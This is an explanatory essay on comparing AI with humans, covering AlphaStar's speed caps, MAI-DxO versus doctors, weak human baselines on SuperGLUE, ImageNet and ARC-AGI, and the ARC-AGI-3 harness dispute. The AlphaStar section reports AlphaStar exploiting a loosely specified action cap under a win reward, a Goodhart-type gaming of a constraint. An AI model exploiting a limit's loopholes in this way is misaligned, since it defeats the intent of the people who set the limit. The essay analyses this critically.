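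This speed may not have been a purely mechanical advantage. MaNa could reach 615 APM when the commands didn't matter, but he was slower in battle, perhaps because he had to decide what to do. If so, some of AlphaStar's advantage came from deciding quickly, which is a large part of being good at StarCraft. But battle commands were also physically harder. Switching between groups takes a keystroke, while clicking on one moving unit in a crowd takes careful aim with a mouse, and AlphaStar didn't have to aim. It is impossible to tell from the replays how much each of these slowed MaNa down.

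### How AlphaStar kept its advantage under the cap

DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) to keep it to human speed. APM is a fairly good proxy among people because every action takes some effort, and players who can make more actions have usually practised more. But the human figures DeepMind used to set the cap included all the repeated and pointless actions. Suppose that a professional's fastest five seconds contain 50 actions, of which 35 are redundant. A program that is also allowed 50 actions, and wastes none, gets more than three times as much done.

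Because the cap averaged actions over time, AlphaStar could also play slowly while it built its base and save its actions for battle. The slow periods lowered its average, which partly explains the figure that DeepMind published to show restraint. The limits also did not spread out the 50 actions allowed within a five-second period, so AlphaStar could in principle have made most of them in one second.

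This is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Among human players, APM was linked to what a player could achieve, but that link failed for AlphaStar, which had perfect aim and no nervous habits. Nothing suggests that DeepMind chose the cap to preserve the advantage. Rewarding AlphaStar for wins was enough to produce the result.

TLO, who advised DeepMind, later told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's style had been "a little bit degenerate" before the limits became stricter. It often favoured one type of unit and ended the game with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind tightened the limits. This fits Korzekwa's analysis well and suggests that the loose cap had also made it less necessary for AlphaStar to learn strategy.

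IBM made Watson press the same button as the human contestants on Jeopardy!. This rule had a similar flaw, because pressing the button was not what made people slow.

### The game MaNa won

DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaStar that had to spend actions moving a camera around the map. It received detailed information only about the part of the map on screen and could act only there. MaNa beat this version in a live match on 24 January 2019. He kept sending a flying transport with troops to AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar chased it with units that couldn't shoot at aircraft.

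Critics could take the loss as proof that AlphaStar had depended on seeing the whole map. Korzekwa considered three explanations:

- AlphaStar couldn't cope with the camera. It seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, which is what one would expect from a player that has to remember what is happening off screen.
- It hadn't trained enough. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that beat TLO had also had about half the training, and they lost 94% of their practice games to the agents that later beat MaNa.
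- It had always had flaws that a good player could exploit, and MaNa had now found one.

Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were mainly responsible, but found it hard to dismiss the exploitable flaws.

DeepMind's comparison gives some reason to doubt the first two explanations. DeepMind trained two new agents for seven days, one with the camera and one without, and their ratings were nearly equal. Both exceeded 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale, while the agents that beat MaNa had been rated at nearly 7,000. If the version that MaNa beat was as strong as this rating implies, neither the camera nor the short training had weakened it much. The comparison with the agents that beat TLO may also be misleading, since the new agents could practise against an already strong league from the start.

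But these ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar. They show that the camera made little difference against opponents that played like AlphaStar, few of which may ever have tried MaNa's trick with the transport. Such ratings don't reflect a weakness that no opponent in the league exploits. That weakness must be at least part of the reason AlphaStar lost to MaNa, because a competent human player would have built something that could shoot the transport down.

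The result can't show whether the December agents had the same flaw. MaNa faced a different agent in each game, so he never had the chance to find a weakness in one and exploit it in the next. This was an information advantage for AlphaStar, much like Deep Blue's unpublished games. By January he had also had a month to think about his losses. The camera, the agent and MaNa's experience all changed at once, and a single game can't separate their effects. To isolate the camera's effect, DeepMind could have had MaNa play a series against two equally trained agents, one with the camera and one without, without telling him which was which.

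### Anonymous games online

DeepMind tested AlphaStar again in the summer of 2019 on StarCraft II's public European ladder, where software matches players of similar skill. Players could agree to take part, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they did not know when they were facing it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published the results in *Nature* as *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They wrote that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches, and that they had settled the conditions with professional players and Blizzard.

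AlphaStar now had to use a camera in every game. It could make at most 22 actions, including camera moves, in any five seconds. That was less than half the earlier limit of 50, if DeepMind counted actions in the same way. AlphaStar acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation. It also had to decide in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to react to something unexpected that happened in between.

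This limit is stricter than the old one but still generous. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), one action combines selecting units, choosing an order and choosing a target, which the game may count as three actions. 22 actions in five seconds can therefore register in the game as 792 APM. To match this rate, a person would have to complete all three steps every 0.23 seconds.

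Some differences in what each side could see and do also remained. AlphaStar received facts that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon a unit could attack again. It could select its own units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a person can. But it was less precise than a person when aiming at places within the camera's view, because it chose them from a fairly coarse grid.

Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's peak speeds were well below human ones. Playing Protoss, it exceeded 503 effective actions per minute 0.1% of the time, while the equivalent threshold for humans was 739. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in January, which is that holding down a key inflates the human peaks. The highest figure for a human Zerg player was 4,166, or about 69 actions a second, which nobody can reach any other way. AlphaStar's average as Protoss was slightly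 above the human average, at 187 against 165.

TLO's judgement is better evidence that the conditions were reasonable. He said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. But he co-authored the paper, so he wasn't a neutral judge. MaNa, who wasn't an author, said that the limits made the games compelling and that he could still spot AlphaStar's weaknesses.

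Each of the three final agents, one per race, played 30 games. They ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server, which put them in Grandmaster, the top league. Vinyals and colleagues also report that TLO's rating averaged 6,336 over his 200 most recent games. Their formula for converting ratings into win probabilities gives an estimate of how a rematch might have gone.

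| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating | Estimated chance of beating TLO in one game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 19% |

Thirty games leave each rating uncertain by more than a hundred points, so the Protoss agent may well have been TLO's equal. AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 in December, but he was playing his weaker race, and AlphaStar had practised only one race on one map and had the looser limits and the full view. The ladder result is impressive, but it supports a different claim from the one many people took from the December matches. Under conditions closer to human ones, AlphaStar was about as good as a strong professional with its best race, and clearly worse than the best players with its other two races.

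The anonymous games also gave DeepMind little evidence of how AlphaStar would do against people who had studied it, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. Korzekwa watched games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, and saw it block its own units in with buildings, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stick with failing plans. A Dutch player called Lowko beat it and identified it afterwards from the replay, partly because it never used the keyboard shortcuts for groups of units that all strong players rely on. DeepMind had to stop one round of testing early when players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's.

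### What DeepMind measured by changing the limits

The *Nature* paper includes ablations of both the camera and the speed limit. DeepMind tested the camera's effect on agents trained only to imitate human games. Against the strongest standard opponent built into StarCraft, these agents won 96% of games when they could see the whole map and 87% when they had to use the camera. Using the camera more than tripled their losses, from 4% to 13%. This shows that a full view is an advantage, but the size of the effect may be different for fully trained agents or against human opponents, who would exploit a player's blind spots much more than a simple program does.

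For speed, DeepMind trained agents under different limits and rated them in games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents.

| Limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the speed limit made almost no difference. At a quarter of the limit, about one action a second, the agent lost only 121 points. Agents that could act faster did worse, possibly because they spent their training refining their fighting and explored fewer strategies. That explanation would fit TLO's description of the earlier version. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's skills "were made possible because of the limitations we imposed".

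These figures are the best evidence that the final AlphaStar didn't depend on extreme speed, but they can't show that DeepMind's January claim about the December games was right. DeepMind ran the tests with one race on one map and with much less training than the final agents received. With more training, the faster agents might have learned strategy as well and overtaken the slower ones. The opponents were also programs, and a faster program might gain more against professionals, who depend on the opponent being unable to defend everywhere at once, than against another program that is just as fast.

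DeepMind also varied speed and the camera separately. As in the key-finding game, an agent might need only one of the two advantages. To determine how much each contributed in the December matches, a strong agent would have to play professionals with both advantages, with one, and with neither. No published AlphaStar matches made this comparison.

### Reaction times in other contests

Researchers have handled speed differently in other games. When DeepMind compared a program with a professional tester on old Atari games in 2015, the program chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. DeepMind also tested a player that pressed buttons at random, and limited it to ten actions a second, roughly the fastest a person can press the fire button. A faster random player could have scored misleadingly well in a few games. The program was thus allowed to act faster than what DeepMind considered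 the human limit.

In 2019 DeepMind published work on agents that played a capture-the-flag version of the shooting game Quake III. The agents reacted to a newly visible opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with about 559 for people, and hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48%. DeepMind then trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players won only 21% of games against them. Testing agents with a delay is better than just announcing a cap, because it shows how much of their lead remains when their speed advantage shrinks, but this test did not limit their aim.

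Sony did something similar in 2022 with a program that drove in the racing game Gran Turismo. In separate tests, Sony delayed the program's input by 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and the program beat the best human lap time each time. The longer delays are about as long as a person's reaction time, so quick reactions can't explain the program's lap times. But a lap alone on a track is a fairly easy test, because nothing unexpected happens and a driver can plan every corner in advance. A delay would probably hurt more in a crowded race.

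Physical races raise the same problem. Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots in 2023. It needed about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. It could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground can't feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

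In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It steered by a single forward-facing camera, which gave it a view of the course similar to the one human pilots see in their goggles. But the drone's neural network sent commands straight to the motors, while a human pilot moves two sticks and a flight controller on the drone translates those movements into motor speeds. Running the same network through an ordinary flight controller, with a delay of about 200 milliseconds, would show how much of the drone's winning speed came from choosing a better line through the gates.

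## When the people in the comparison are the ones held back

DeepMind capped AlphaStar's speed to bring it closer to its human opponents. A machine can also gain an advantage when an experimenter takes away something that people normally have. At work, a doctor can look things up, ask a colleague and read the patient's history, but in an experiment the same doctor may have none of these. Other participants may be untrained, rushed or paid too little to try hard.

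These disputes are about the human baseline. The term covers the human score in a comparison and the people and conditions that produced it, though headlines usually include only the score.

### Doctors without their books

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them because they are very difficult and instructive. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* called this rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

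MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model with access to the full case file supplies the results, making up plausible ones for tests that the file doesn't mention. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

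| | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience | One language model (OpenAI's o3) in five roles |
| Cases | The 56 most recent | All 304 |
| Permitted actions | Questions and tests, with no outside sources | Questions and tests |
| Correct diagnoses | 19.9% on average, 41% for the best doctor | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on the version |

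The doctors each worked alone, though the word "group" in Microsoft's announcement might suggest that they conferred. In the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5%, several simulated panels worked on the same case and another panel chose the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams.

The harness explains little of the AI's lead over the doctors. With only a short prompt, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right, and the older GPT-4o got 49.3%, more than the best doctor. The difference in cases probably didn't put the doctors at a disadvantage, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

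The rule against outside sources is harder to dismiss. The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical information. Nori and colleagues explain that the original cases are online, so a doctor might have looked up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the study was meant to measure the doctors' own ability. A guest on the surgery podcast Behind the Knife defended the rule in the episode *Journal review in artificial intelligence four times better than us*, calling it a design choice and not necessarily a flaw in the study.

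In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the rule stopped doctors from consulting the textbooks and colleagues that modern medicine depends on. They also consider 21 generalists too few, and the cases too unusual, to support broad conclusions.

The number of doctors is the weakest of these objections. If accuracy varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 21 doctors would have a standard error of about 2 points, far smaller than the 60-point gap. The choice of generalists matters more. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and a generalist would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The doctors spent an average of 11.8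 minutes on each case.

The ban on outside sources held the doctors back much more than MAI-DxO, even though it applied to both, because a language model has already absorbed a great deal of medical writing in training. The study is good evidence that the system diagnoses rare diseases better than a generalist working from memory, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with doctors at work.

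### The same test with the books open

In October 2026 *Science* published a newer version of the study, in which doctors could consult reference materials. They diagnosed 36.1% of the cases correctly, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO's lead had shrunk from at least 60 percentage points to 47, which is still very large.

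The reference materials may not account for the whole 16-point rise in the doctors' score, because other things about the human side may have changed too. The AI system did change. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, says the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models.

The new study also included 325 records from emergency departments, where MAI-DxO got 80.3% right and doctors 46.8%. The gap on these more ordinary cases was about 34 points, so the journal's puzzles probably exaggerate the system's general lead. As Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) pointed out, the doctors were still not specialists working together, which is how a hospital would normally treat the hardest cases.

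An earlier Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025), measured the value of looking things up more directly. Doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for cases from the same journal. The correct diagnosis appeared on 33.6% of the lists they made unaided and 44.4% of those they made with a search engine. Google's model, working alone, included it 59.1% of the time, so search closed a little over 40% of the gap between the unaided doctors and the model.

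Another way to equalize information is to give both sides the same incomplete record. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Beth Israel hospital in Boston tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, using only what had been available to the physicians at the time. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. Because the information was matched, this 12-point lead is more convincing than a 60-point lead would be without matching. But the doctors in the comparison also worked from records, whereas a doctor on duty can see the patient.

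Studies of medical imaging have had this problem for longer. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu et al., 2019) found that programs and professionals were about equally accurate. But only four of the studies it reviewed gave the professionals additional clinical information, which they would have in practice. *Accuracy of diagnostic tests read with and without clinical information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) had found that such information helps people read tests more accurately, mainly because they miss fewer cases. Programs might benefit from it too. The 2019 result therefore applies to reading an image in isolation, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

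### Human scores on language and image tests

Doctors in these studies were at least working in their own profession, whereas the human scores on many language benchmarks came from people doing small paid tasks online.

SuperGLUE is a set of ten reading and reasoning tasks, and SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. By early 2023, the best systems had passed the human baseline on six of the SuperGLUE tasks, and humans ranked 30th on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023).

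On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, about 3% of the machines' test. With so few questions, their score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the best of the five leading machines was ahead by 3.4. On ReCoRD, a reading task, machines beat workers paid an average of $3.60 an hour by up to 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay contributed to the gap, though nobody tested whether better-paid workers would have done better.

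Some of the official answers were also wrong. In one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the answer key it is bad to wash your hair with it. In another item, "Mass of the object" counts as correct but "The object's mass" counts as wrong. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a program that has learned the quirks of the data may get them right.

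The human side also had some help, because on most SuperGLUE tasks the human score came from a majority vote among several people, which removes many individual mistakes. The comparisons were too poor to tell whether people or machines were better, and Declerck and colleagues accept that their criticisms don't show that people were still ahead.

The most famous human baseline in computer vision, for the ImageNet benchmark, depended largely on one person's patience. In this benchmark, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including about 120 breeds of dog, with five guesses per photograph. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94%, below the 5.1% they gave as human-level performance.

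*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) describes where that figure comes from. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more. A second person practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong.

Karpathy's error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points shows only that the program and Karpathy were about equally good. The second person's result also suggests that practice matters a great deal, because much of the difficulty is in learning the categories. Most people can't name 120 breeds of dog, even if they can see the dogs perfectly well.

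### The human panel on ARC-AGI-2

The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, listed a human panel at 100%, which doesn't mean that anyone solved every puzzle.

ARC Prize tested about 400 people in a conference room in San Diego. On average, nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. A puzzle passed if at least two people solved it, or at least one part of it, within two tries. The 100% human score means that every puzzle in the benchmark passed, which was guaranteed because ARC Prize had left out the puzzles that failed.

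ARC Prize's own data also provide an estimate of a typical tester's score. An average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles behind the leaderboard scores. That is 53% if nine people tried each puzzle and 48% if ten did. ARC Prize has also published higher averages, including 75%, but that figure seems to reflect mostly easier practice puzzles.

The two numbers are perfectly compatible. Suppose that each of nine people has a 53% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

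1 − 0.47⁹ − 9 × 0.53 × 0.47⁸ ≈ 98.8%

So nearly every puzzle would pass, although each person would fail almost half of them. Some very hard puzzles would also pass by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of nine will solve it.

The average of 53% may understate what these people could do. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus a fee for attending. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have given up quickly on hard puzzles and looked for easier ones.

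The 100% figure is a sensible measure of whether people can solve these puzzles at all. But when it appears on a leaderboard next to a single model's score, readers will take it for one person's score. The leaderboard made this worse by listing 98% for humans on the older ARC-AGI-1, which was the score of one person who had attempted all 100 puzzles. A reader would naturally conclude that people find the newer puzzles slightly easier, though ARC Prize had designed them to be harder.

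### How the choice of human changes the date

GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, roughly matching the average tester but reaching only about half the panel's score. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%, far above the average tester but still below the panel. In both months, whether AI had passed people on this benchmark depended on whether "people" meant the average tester or the panel.

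The program that won the 2013 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 11.7%, slightly lower than the second annotator's. Programs caught up with Karpathy, the first annotator, in 2015.

The rule for combining people's answers can matter as much as the choice of people. Suppose five people take a test, each gets 80% of the questions right, and their mistakes are independent.

| How the answers count | Human baseline |
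| --- | --- |
| Average person | 80% |
| Majority vote | 94.2% |
| At least two people right | 99.3% |
| At least one person right | 99.97% |

A machine that improves by five points a year would pass the majority vote almost three years after it passed the average person, and would need another year to reach the human score under the rule ARC Prize used. In reality, people tend to get the same questions wrong, so pooling their answers helps less than this.

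The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that might replace one worker should look at the average worker, or at the one it employs. A hospital that wants to replace a case conference needs to know how well the conference does. The best person matters for claims like the one about Deep Blue, which played the world champion. Declerck and colleagues contrast such matches with language benchmarks, whose makers often estimated the human score vaguely and treated it as just a level for systems to beat.

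Pooling of answers should also apply to both sides or to neither. If a model gets several attempts and submits the best-supported answer, as MAI-DxO did in its highest-scoring version, a panel of people is a more natural opponent than one person.

### How common poor baselines are

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found widespread faults. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) lists some of them: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. BoolQ's human score had the first two faults and possibly the third. Under standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should now report who the human participants were and how their test differed from the model's.

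Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, propose to replace "human level" with a position on a scale for the whole world's population. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A question that 60% of tested students can answer has a level of 0.22 among those students. If 20% of the world's population could answer it, its level on the global scale would be 0.70. A separate base is estimated for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, so that a level means roughly the same thing for each.

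Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start with published results from school examinations and other tests, and use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, education, health and so on. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions made only small errors.

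This check is a reasonable start, but extending results from some test-takers to all of them is a much smaller step than extending them from schoolchildren to every adult alive. The published results of these examinations may also have been in the model's training data, which would make its predictions look better than they should. And a scale for the whole population can't correct for a test in which people lacked their usual tools, because it is based on scores obtained under those conditions.

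### When the human side gets too much help

Giving people generous conditions can hide a machine's lead, just as harsh conditions can exaggerate it. In the example of the five test-takers, a machine that scores 90% outscores each of them but loses to their majority vote, so a report that gave only the vote would omit the machine's lead over individuals.

Selecting the questions can have a similar effect. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which removed the ones where a machine might have succeeded and people failed. This suits a benchmark designed to find things people can do and machines can't, but it makes the reverse hard to detect.

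Giving people AI tools also makes the result harder to interpret, as when a chess player copies a program's moves, but it may not raise the human score by much. In a trial reported by Medical Brief, doctors who could use ChatGPT averaged 76% on diagnosing cases and explaining their reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 90% for ChatGPT alone. Many of the doctors stuck to their own diagnosis when the chatbot suggested a better one, so access to a tool is a poor measure of how much help someone has received.

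OpenAI's recent medical comparisons gave physicians generous conditions but did not let them use AI. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on a benchmark of clinical conversations, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from physicians who had deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, which should have made the test harder for the model. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those that doctors wrote under similar conditions.

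These results address the complaint about missing books quite well, but they don't show whether the doctors were used to this kind of task. ChatGPT constantly writes thorough replies to typed health questions, and OpenAI uses physicians' feedback on such replies to improve it. Most doctors have far less practice at writing them than at talking to patients.

Researchers can also hold back the machine by testing an old or weak model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. They rated the models on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies partly on guesses about test dates. Among 746 papers that gave the date,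 the median gap was 3.52 points.

About half of the abstracts nevertheless included conclusions about "AI" in general. If a paper reports that doctors beat GPT-4o mini with its tools switched off, a reader may conclude that doctors still beat AI, even though a stronger model was already available at the time.

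## Memory and surrounding software in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

Even a current model can look weak because of the software around it. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, whereas the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking.

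### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games. It published 25 and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for its prize competition. It calls the first 55 semi-private because it has to send them to the model developers' servers.

Each game is a series of levels played on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games have no instructions and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols.

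According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, then h/a is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 10 scores 100%. ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, so the amount of thinking a model does between them doesn't directly affect its score.

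The formula allows up to 132% on a level, though ARC Prize describes the maximum as 115%. Efficient play on one level can make up for poor play on another, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more because each level's weight equals its number. In a five-level game, a model that plays the first four levels perfectly and fails the last scores 10/15, or 66.7%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize models that try moves blindly until something works. This makes low scores hard to interpret, because very different performances can earn similar scores. A model that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that plays the first two of five levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 20%.

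To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the model in the first example would not have reached 100 actions in an official run. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible because a level finished right at the limit earns only 4%. But the levels come in sequence, so a model stopped on level 3 also loses any chance at the later levels, which carry the most weight. A slow learner could therefore lose much more than 4%.

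### Which human counts as 100%

About ten people tried each game, and at launch the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among them. In a Hacker News thread titled *ARC-AGI-3*, someone posted a critic's list of complaints, including that a model could perform at a human level and still score below 100%. This complaint was correct, because if the second-best player needed 10 actions and a typical player needed 14, a model that also needed 14 scored 51%.

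In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the upper median among the players who completed the level, or third place if four or five people did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. The leading models scored below 1% at the time, so ARC Prize is unlikely to have picked the new baseline to help or hurt any of them.

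The median still leaves out everyone who failed the level, and many did. In ARC Prize's published records of 342 attempts at the public games, players completed every level in 145, or 42%. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, a measure much like the panel score on ARC-AGI-2.

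Imnimo, a commenter in the Hacker News thread, asked what a program would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen human tester in each game. OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games roughly answers this. In *momom2's Shortform*, a critic on the forum LessWrong used ARC Prize's graphs to get a range of 40% to 80%. By contrast, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said in July that humans "reliably score >90%".

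The public records rule out that last figure as an average. The longest public game has ten levels, and a player who finishes nine of them can score at most 82%. Many players got stuck much earlier, but even if everyone who failed had got stuck only on the final level, and everyone had played efficiently, the average would have been just under 90%.

The testing conditions may also have made people look less efficient than they could be. They received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, with nothing extra for using few actions, and ARC Prize asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes. That gave them a reason to try something quickly instead of thinking longer. The models also have no information about how ARC Prize scores them, but they can reason without a time limit before each move.

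### The case against harnesses

ARC Prize originally said it would use no harness for its official scores. It wanted to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and it worried that developers would tune systems to the public ARC-AGI-3 games or build in strategies for games of this kind.

ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them could mean. Unlike that program, a system whose harness supplies good strategies may play new games well, but ARC Prize objected that its score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, wrote in the Hacker News thread that an AGI would not need this help: "If a harness is needed, it can make its own."

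ARC Prize also had some experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but in BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids, since they did so well with the right strategy. It also concluded that a score achieved with a handcrafted harness was a poor measure of progress towards AGI, since the harness's benefits did not carry over to games its designers hadn't seen.

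The first conclusion follows, at least for TR87, but the second is much weaker. TR87 isn't one of the three games that ARC Prize lists as the researchers' targets, so the benefits seem to have carried over when the score jumped to 97.1%. BP35 is also exceptionally hard. Only one in seven people who tried it finished, compared with half for TR87. The harness may have failed there because the model couldn't solve the game, rather than because the harness was too specialized.

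The Duke harness, one of the best-performing early harnesses, also had little to do with the rules of any particular game. It was mostly a form of memory, since its main feature let the model write code to search the record of its earlier moves. ARC Prize's paper notes that the large grids quickly use up the amount of text a model can take in at once, and describes managing this as a central challenge. ARC Prize used the Duke harness as an example of what to keep out.

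"No harness" was also not quite accurate. Some program has to show the model the grid, pass on its moves and control how much of the game's history it sees, and ARC Prize's own program did all of this. That program was minimal, but how it handled the history mattered a great deal.

### What the official harness threw away

In May 2026 ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. They mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. They also failed to learn from success. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, and kept that idea through the second level, where it no longer worked.

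GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea but then dropped it. In one game it correctly described the level as working like a mirror, then went back to suggesting that the game might be Pong or Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize interpreted this as the model's failure to condense its observations into a theory.

After reading this analysis, OpenAI looked at runs by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and found another possible explanation. Its models reason in private messages before they reply. OpenAI's own products keep those messages in the conversation, but ARC Prize's harness dropped them after each move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. Any player who lost that reasoning would probably also keep going back to asking what kind of game it was.

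The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 screens. Some later levels take people around 50 actions, so the start of a level could be deleted before a model finished it.

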